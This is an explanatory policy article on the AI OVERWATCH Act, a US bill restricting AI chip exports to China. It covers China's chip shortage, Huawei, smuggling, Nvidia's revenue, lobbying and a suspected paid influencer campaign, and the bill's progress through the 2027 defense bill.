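Chinese AI companies say openly that they are short of chips. At a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. He gave the shortage of computing power as the main reason. Another Chinese scientist said the gap with the United States "might even be widening". Feith adds that leaders at Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

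These statements deserve some caution. Pottinger, who supports export controls, chose the two January quotations for his testimony to Mast's committee. A company may also exaggerate a shortage to get more government help or explain why its models are behind. Still, the companies' behavior fits what they say. Chinese buyers have sought chips in large numbers, and some have apparently paid smugglers for them.

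The lower quality of Chinese chips makes the shortage worse. According to Feith, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on sale for about three months by June 2026, was still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He cites research from the Council on Foreign Relations that found Nvidia's leading chips to be five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The gap could reach 17 times by 2027, according to the same research, but that forecast depends on both companies releasing the chips they have planned.

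It is much harder to measure how far the shortage has slowed Chinese AI. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, which is a small gap for companies with so much less computing power. One explanation is good engineering, which can make up for some of the missing chips. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Feith says Chinese labs do this to American models on a large scale. Distillation lets a company copy some results of American computing power without owning the chips, so the small gap does not show that the chips are unimportant. It does suggest that withholding them delays Chinese developers rather than stopping them.

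### Would a ban help Huawei?

A ban would increase demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei probably could not make many more of them in the short run. Suppose Huawei can make 300,000 chips in a year and Chinese companies want a million. If Washington bans exports of American chips to China, more buyers will compete for the same 300,000. Huawei can raise its prices and spend the extra money on new factories, but those take years to build and equip.

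The long-run effect therefore depends heavily on whether Huawei's suppliers can buy advanced chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, because Huawei's extra revenue is worth much more if they can. Feith says China still buys enormous amounts of this equipment, and he calls the equipment possibly the most important export-control issue. A policy that withheld chips but let China keep buying the machines would give Huawei both a protected market and the means to supply it.

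The AI OVERWATCH Act covers chips but not the machines that make them, so supporters want Congress to pass it together with the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to restrict equipment sales too. Feith cites extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips, as proof that such controls work. Washington has worked with the Dutch government since 2019 to keep these machines out of China, and he credits that effort with helping to stop China from making the most advanced chips at scale.

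Feith also denies that export controls drive China to build its own chips. China became dominant or self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, and its government wanted technological independence long before the chip restrictions. He concludes that relaxing controls would "subsidize" Chinese chipmaking rather than prevent it.

His examples show that China builds its own industries even when it can buy from abroad, but they don't rule out that controls affect how fast it builds them. A Chinese company that can buy H200s has less reason to struggle with Huawei's software, and some engineers who now fix problems on Huawei's chips would work on something else. Sacks is probably right that a ban strengthens Huawei to some extent. His argument fails only if that help is small compared with what Chinese AI developers lose, or if Beijing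 would give Huawei the same protection anyway.

### Why is Beijing turning chips away?

China's government has treated American chips much as a protectionist would. It discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, and when Trump approved H200 sales to China that December, officials called emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders. Beijing later gave some companies conditional approval to buy the H200, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well.

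The sales figures are consistent with this. Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the new licenses by its quarterly report of November 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The US government was partly responsible, though. The Trump administration planned to take 15 percent of the proceeds, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that the government had not yet published a rule for collecting it, Fortune (2025) reported.

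The H200 did only slightly better at first. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in its second quarter of 2026, and it has said that the licenses granted in May attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Requests for 3.4 million chips make weak demand an unlikely explanation, and the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing was holding sales back.

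Some analysts think Beijing is feigning a lack of interest in the H200 in the hope that Washington will offer Blackwell. McGuire calls its refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies badly need any computing power they can get. The tactic appears to have worked before. China turned down the H20, and Trump offered the much faster H200 five months after allowing the H20.

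Others think Beijing is pursuing industrial policy and wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei even if that slows their AI work for a few years. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that China's determination to innovate independently would stay "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia's chips. He described imports as a way to catch up.

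The Chinese government wants both chip independence and the best chips it can get in the meantime, according to AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, cited by Khawam. Feith adds that officials in Beijing may disagree among themselves, and that some may see no need for the H200 because Chinese companies already get better chips by smuggling them, buying them abroad or renting them.

The industrial-policy explanation has become more plausible over time. If Beijing only wanted a better offer, it would have had to accept a year of lost computing power while Washington kept refusing to sell Blackwell. But Beijing could still be waiting for a better offer, since Trump could change his mind again.

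The bill could help show whether Beijing is limiting H200 imports to bargain for Blackwells or to protect Huawei. If Congress banned Blackwell sales by law, Beijing would have much less reason to hold out for them. Once BIS could license H200s again, Beijing would probably let more of them in if it had been bargaining, but would keep limiting them if it was protecting Huawei.

Under either reading, Sacks' plan to take customers from Huawei through American sales depends on Beijing letting those customers buy freely, which it has not done. Requiring companies to buy Chinese chips along with American ones guarantees Huawei a market even when Washington allows sales.

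Beijing's conduct also weakens the case for the bill's rules on the H200. The strongest reason to keep them is that Beijing could change its policy overnight, and hundreds of thousands of chips could then cross from Hong Kong to the mainland.

### Smuggling and purchases abroad

Feith cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that smugglers brought American chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The H100 calculates as fast as the H200, so the same figures apply to H200s. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million.

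The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which is unsurprising because smugglers hide their trade. Even at the middle figure, smuggling would have supplied more computing power than Chinese factories were expected to produce in all of 2026.

Criminal cases show how the trade works. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of a made-up company, the Associated Press reported. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. According to Feith, the case would be the largest in the history of US export controls.

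The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. US authorities are investigating whether it violated export rules by sending advanced chips to Chinese companies. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips went to other places and passed through Singapore only on paper. As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges, and much of what is known came from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

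A New York Times investigation found that Nvidia repeatedly overlooked signs that its chips were reaching China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that some of Nvidia's license requests relied on possible smuggling fronts. Nvidia has promised to hire three new compliance and security officers and to keep inspecting chips at customers' sites.

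Chinese companies apparently also had a legal way to get Blackwell chips. Feith says the Trump administration accidentally left a gap that let these companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia buy servers containing the chips when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a license. The bill's buyer test would keep a future administration from accidentally reopening the gap.

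The bill would do much less about smuggling than about legal sales, since it gives BIS no new inspectors or tracking technology. Closing legal routes could even raise the price smugglers charge. Supporters of legal sales can fairly argue that a buyer with a licensed H200 has less need for a smuggled one.

Smuggling is still a poor substitute for legal sales. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers moved an average of about 200,000 chips a year after the controls began in 2022, while BIS approved 880,000 in about six months. Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's normal support, and a buyer cannot plan a huge data center around deliveries that customs officers might seize. Legal H200 sales would not end smuggling, because smugglers also sell Blackwell chips, which no license covers.

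### How much money would Nvidia and AMD lose?

Sales to China are currently a small part of Nvidia's business. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. It earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips in China, about 2 percent of its data-center revenue. For the following quarter, it expects revenue of about $130 billion without any data-center chip sales to China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

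The potential sales are much larger. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per approved chip, the 880,000 chips would bring in $22 billion, and the $2.4 billion that Nvidia actually earned would correspond to about 96,000 chips. Capturing the whole $50 billion market that Huang described would add about 11 percent to Nvidia's current revenue, if he meant $50 billion a year. That is an upper limit, since Beijing would not let Nvidia take every sale from Huawei.

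Some of that revenue would replace sales to other customers. When Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell a chip withheld from China to a customer elsewhere. A ban costs it the full price of a chip only if that chip then goes unsold or the factory capacity goes unused.

The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research looks weak for Nvidia. In the three months to 26 July 2026, the company spent $7.1 billion on research and development and returned about $26 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases (Nvidia, 2026). It could replace any research money lost in China by buying back slightly fewer shares. The claim would be stronger for a smaller chipmaker with thinner profits.

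AMD's stake is harder to estimate because the published total of approved chips counts its MI325X together with Nvidia's H200. AMD's next chips would face the same ban as Nvidia's, so it would also lose the chance to win Chinese customers with newer products.

Sudden policy changes can cost chipmakers more than a stable ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge over the H20 ban, mainly for chips and parts it had ordered for China and could no longer sell there. A company that knows a chip is illegal to sell in China will not build a version for that market. But the bill would be another sudden change, because it would cancel existing licenses. If Nvidia still owned some of the H200s in Hong Kong, it would have to find other buyers or write down their value.

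### How has Beijing responded to the bill?

China's government objects to the bill even though China itself restricts the same chips. Chow reported that embassy spokesman Liu Chang told the United States to "stop politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology in July 2026, after reports that the Senate would add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills to its defense bill. In another statement that year, Beijing warned that these and similar measures would seriously harm the international trade order, according to Roll Call.

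Beijing has reason to object even if it does not want many H200s now, because it would rather make that choice itself and keep the option of buying better chips later. It may also care more about the MATCH Act, since losing access to chipmaking equipment would hurt its plan to replace American chips. The embassy criticized the three bills together, so its statement does not show which one worries Beijing most.

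Beijing could retaliate against a ban. In 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. The Trump administration shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate, according to Feith. If Beijing made a similar threat over a ban written into law, the administration could not suspend the ban without going back to Congress. Supporters count that as a strength, because Beijing would gain less by making the threat. But if China retaliated anyway, the president would have one less concession to offer in return for ending the retaliation.

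## Who backed and fought the bill, and how far has it got?

The AI OVERWATCH Act has strong support from both parties in Congress. Its best-known opponents have been Nvidia and some of President Trump's allies, including David Sacks, who was his AI adviser when the fight began. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but neither house appears to have passed it as a separate bill. Its supporters instead sought to add it to the annual defense bill. By 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the measure but had not released the final text.

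### The committee meeting

On 21 January 2026, the committee replaced the December text with Brian Mast's substitute. Nobody objected, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Mast said the new text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* links that help to a change that lets the administration add countries to the bill's list.

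Agency lawyers routinely give this kind of help, commenting on whether a draft would work without committing the administration to support it. Mast's remark therefore suggests that some officials were helping with the wording while Sacks attacked the bill in public, but not that the administration endorsed it.

Mast defended the bill by comparing chips with weapons. He told the committee that if the chips were only for video games, Nvidia's Jensen Huang could sell as many as he wanted to anybody. Mast said Congress should have a say because the chips would shape the future of war.

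Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred a stricter bill. In December 2025 he introduced one that would have banned sales of the H200 and more powerful chips, but the committee had not taken it up. He supported Mast's bill because he thought the new restricted class would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least two years. He also said the bill's "robust guardrails" would delay H200 sales and let Congress review them.

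Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, proposed a nonbinding statement that selling H200 chips to China endangers national security. The committee rejected it along party lines after Mast objected that it would "disregard" the security conditions in the bill.

Republicans Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky cast the two votes against the bill, and neither explained his vote at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present", which counts as neither yes nor no. He argued that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that the review would delay chip production. He wanted the administration's help in revising the bill and suggested moving the review to the start of the licensing process.

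Issa's suggestion would let chipmakers find out whether Congress objected before they ordered parts for a sale. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not yet have settled the license conditions or written its certifications, so Congress would have much less information with which to judge the sale.

### Who supports it?

When the committee voted, the bill had 15 cosponsors, all Republicans. The original cosponsors included John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, and Rick Crawford, who chairs its Intelligence Committee. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast said he had seen foreign adversaries use American technology to strengthen their armed forces.

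The House Foreign Affairs Committee listed five organizations that backed the bill:

- FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies
- American Compass, a conservative economic policy group
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards
- the American Security Fund
- Exiger, a company that assesses supply-chain risks

Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbied the committee. Before the vote, it gave Republican members a fact sheet that answered the main criticisms and argued that the bill would support Trump's AI plan by speeding up exports to allies, Axios reported.

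The technology industry split over the bill. Microsoft endorsed it, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Khawam points out that these positions match the companies' commercial interests. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Microsoft could also benefit from the exemption for trusted American companies, since it builds data centers around the world.

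### Sacks and Nvidia against Mast

Sacks began publicly attacking the bill on 15 January 2026, the day the H200 rule took effect. He shared a post by an account called Wall Street Mav, which claimed that the bill would weaken Trump's position against China and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. Sacks commented, "Correct." Model Republic acknowledges that he may have been endorsing only the argument about presidential power.

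Mast answered that the bill continued Trump's own policy of keeping the best chips from China. He wrote that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s, but that he himself would advise the opposite. He told Axios (2026) that his job was "not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang.

An unnamed White House ally told the same outlet that Mast seemed to be competing to become "Huawei's Employee of the Month". The ally also objected that the bill would let whichever party had a majority in Congress control foreign policy. That exaggerates what the bill does, because a majority alone could not block a sale over a president's veto.

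Huang opposed the bill too. He said Congress had good reason to assign export control to the Commerce Department, and that "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty." Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Axios that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors on American blacklists. He argued that American companies should be able to compete for business that the government had vetted and approved.

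Sacks was the bill's most prominent critic inside the government, but his opposition was not necessarily the administration's official position. He left his post within months, and by June 2026 Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described him as Trump's former AI and crypto czar.

### Did somebody pay influencers to attack the bill?

The same day Sacks posted, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X in very similar words. They included Laura Loomer, who had 1.8 million followers there, and Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. The bill had attracted little public attention until then.

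Model Republic, a newsletter connected to the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, compared the posts two days later. The posts it quoted appeared within about 27 hours of each other. Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race, and seven wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners".

The best evidence of a common source is that two accounts wrote "Al", with a lowercase L, instead of "AI". People rarely make that mistake when typing, so both probably copied the same text. The shared arguments are weaker evidence, because people with the same politics often repeat each other.

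Several of the accounts also had links to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a public relations firm that has paid conservative influencers to post without disclosing the payment. Parscale's company is a partner of the firm. But Model Republic wrote that it did not know whether Influenceable or any other organization had organized these posts. The influencers could have received talking points from political allies and posted them for free.

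Nobody has established who funded the posts, or whether anyone did. Nvidia had a motive, since the bill could cost it billions of dollars in sales, but no published evidence connects the company to the posts. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine influencers the newsletter could reach did not answer its questions. Loomer has strongly denied being paid for her posts.

Some Republicans made accusations that went beyond this evidence. At the committee meeting, Bill Huizenga of Michigan alleged that people were "literally being paid" to oppose the bill. Warren Davidson of Ohio blamed influencers working for "foreign governments and corporate lobbyists". Mast wrote on X that Huang and his "paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies.

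In a February follow-up, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston described a similar burst of posts, also lasting 27 hours, against a Florida bill on data centers. Johnston wrote that the evidence from January pointed to a paid operation, "likely" run by Influenceable, which is a more definite claim than the one in the original article. A second campaign makes an organizer more plausible, but it doesn't identify who paid for the first.

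Some of the posts got basic facts wrong. One claimed that "a long list of degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill, when every cosponsor was a Republican. If the campaign was meant to turn the committee's Republicans against the bill, it failed, since only two of them voted no.

### From a separate bill to the defense bill

The bill next needed a vote in the full House. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who controls the schedule, had not taken a position when the committee approved it, Axios reported. The bill would then have needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could have vetoed it.

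The annual defense bill offered an easier way to pass the chip measures. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach proposals that would struggle to pass alone. A president could then stop the chip measures only by vetoing the whole bill.

Negotiators can also drop a measure from the final defense bill at the last minute, as they did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Senator Jim Banks's bill would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Khawam. Banks says its core principles survived in the H200 rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China won't delay American orders.

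The table shows the main steps since Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Mast introduces H.R. 6875. |
| 21 January 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves it. |
| 30 April 2026 | Banks, Elizabeth Warren and other senators introduce their version, S. 4456. |
| June 2026 | Mast drafts an amendment to add the measure to the House defense bill. |
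| 14 July 2026 | Banks announces that the measure is in the Senate defense bill. |
| 22 July 2026 | The House passes its defense bill. |
| 3 December 2026 | Senator Tim Scott supports adding it to the final defense bill. |

### What happened to Mast's amendment?

The House probably passed its defense bill without Mast's amendment, though the evidence is indirect. Under the rules for the debate, members could offer only amendments listed by the House Rules Committee. The House then approved the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). News reports from July and November describe the chip measures as part of the Senate's bill and don't mention a House version. If the House bill left out the amendment, the full House has never voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act in any form.

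The House bill also included the SAVE America Act, a disputed and unrelated measure on voter eligibility. Senate Democrats could refuse to support a final defense bill that contained it, which would delay the chip measures too.

### What did the Senate agree to in July?

Banks announced in July that he had "secured" a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defense bill. More precisely, it was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of the bill planned to add during the debate. The package contained two other bills on chip exports:

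- **The MATCH Act** would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track advanced AI chips abroad so that they could detect smuggling.

Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed all three bills, called their inclusion "a major step forward". An article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks described the inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators and Senate leaders, but also noted significant opposition to all three bills in the technology industry.

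The Senate could not add the package that day because Democrats blocked the start of debate. They objected to the war with Iran and to the defense bill's cost, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the chip measures have.

The Senate seems not to have passed its own defense bill in the following months. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. A month later, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) still described the three chip bills as under consideration for the Senate version.

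The AI OVERWATCH Act's inclusion in the final defense bill therefore depended on an agreement among congressional leaders, so it was easier to remove than a provision both houses had already passed.

### The autumn lobbying

Nvidia and AMD tried to use that opportunity by lobbying the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. Warren warned that Nvidia's profits could override national security, and she pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would have no part in the negotiations.

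Some conservatives also wanted the measures left out of the defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in November in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress should pass the bill without provisions that would harm the American AI chip industry.

The industry's objections differed from bill to bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored that bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, Newsroom America reported, citing *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

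Foster's account is plausible, since Nvidia has now told some foreign cloud companies to install Nvidia's tracking software. But it concerns only whether tracking is feasible. A company that can meet a requirement may still lobby against it, and Nvidia would lose sales under the AI OVERWATCH Act no matter how well it tracked its chips.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, had more to lose from the MATCH Act. It expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. During the negotiations, lawmakers softened the rules on servicing machines already in China. According to Faisal, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines there but would not face an outright ban. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls with American ones.

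### Scott's endorsement and the Huang hearing

Scott called Huang to a public hearing of his Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Huang had already agreed to testify when Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive in late November. The board said his return posed no national security risk and that the board had relied on input from senior levels of the US government. His return followed allegations about him that Mast called "extremely concerning," and several lawmakers of both parties said it made tighter chip controls more urgent, according to VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said the administration's role in Huang's return showed that Congress had to act.

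Shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott approved adding the three chip bills to the defense bill. His Banking Committee is responsible for export controls in the Senate, and leaders who negotiate a defense bill usually want the consent of the committee chairs whose subjects it covers. Faisal reported that Scott's consent was the last they needed. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, called his support "a significant endorsement."

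Scott opened the hearing by warning Huang to answer carefully and honestly. He wanted Huang to join the "cleanup crew" and not the "cover-up crew" (Knox, 2026, *Tim Scott tells Jensen Huang to be part of the 'cleanup crew'*). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued for all three bills. She wanted to stop sending China chips or the equipment to make them, and to tag chips that leave the United States so officials can tell which country they end up in.

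### Does Nvidia now support the bill?

At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and then asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

This exchange does not make clear what Nvidia supports. Banks accused Nvidia of fighting the GAIN AI Act, so "it" could mean that bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, or the chip measures in general. In his reply, Huang did not confirm that he supported any of them.

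If Nvidia has changed its position, it may have done so partly for business and political reasons. It had stopped shipping H200s to China and expected no revenue from data-center chips there, so opposing the bill would protect little current business. Supporting it could also improve the company's relations with senators who were questioning its compliance with export rules. But Mills reported in September that Nvidia was still trying to weaken the provisions, and its position will remain unclear until it says which text it supports.

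### Where does the White House stand?

The administration does not seem to have taken a clear public position on the measure. In July, according to the article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, the administration had not yet publicly stated its views on any of the three bills, though including them in the defense bill might force it to. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed, which sounds like opposition, but he did not threaten a veto.

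Supporters have tried to make the measure easy for Trump to accept. Banks presents it as writing the president's own restrictions into law. The Senate version seems to drop the strict certifications required by the December text, and it may limit the ban on the most powerful chips to 18 months. These changes would give Trump less reason to object, but would also leave his administration freer to approve H200 sales.

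A veto would be risky for Trump. In December 2020, he vetoed that year's defense bill over unrelated provisions, including one on renaming military bases. Congress overrode the veto within days, its only override in his first term.

### The status on 5 December 2026

As of 4 December, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not law, and negotiators had not released the final defense bill. Nobody outside the negotiations could be sure whether that bill included the act, or which version.

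Once the text of the negotiated defense bill is released, the House and Senate must each pass it in the same form. Members usually vote on the bill as a whole, with little chance to change it, so a chip provision in the released text would probably survive. Trump could then sign the bill, let it become law without his signature, or veto it.

If negotiators drop the measure, its supporters will have very little time to pass it before H.R. 6875 and S. 4456 expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. After that, Mast and Banks would have to introduce new bills and start again in committee.
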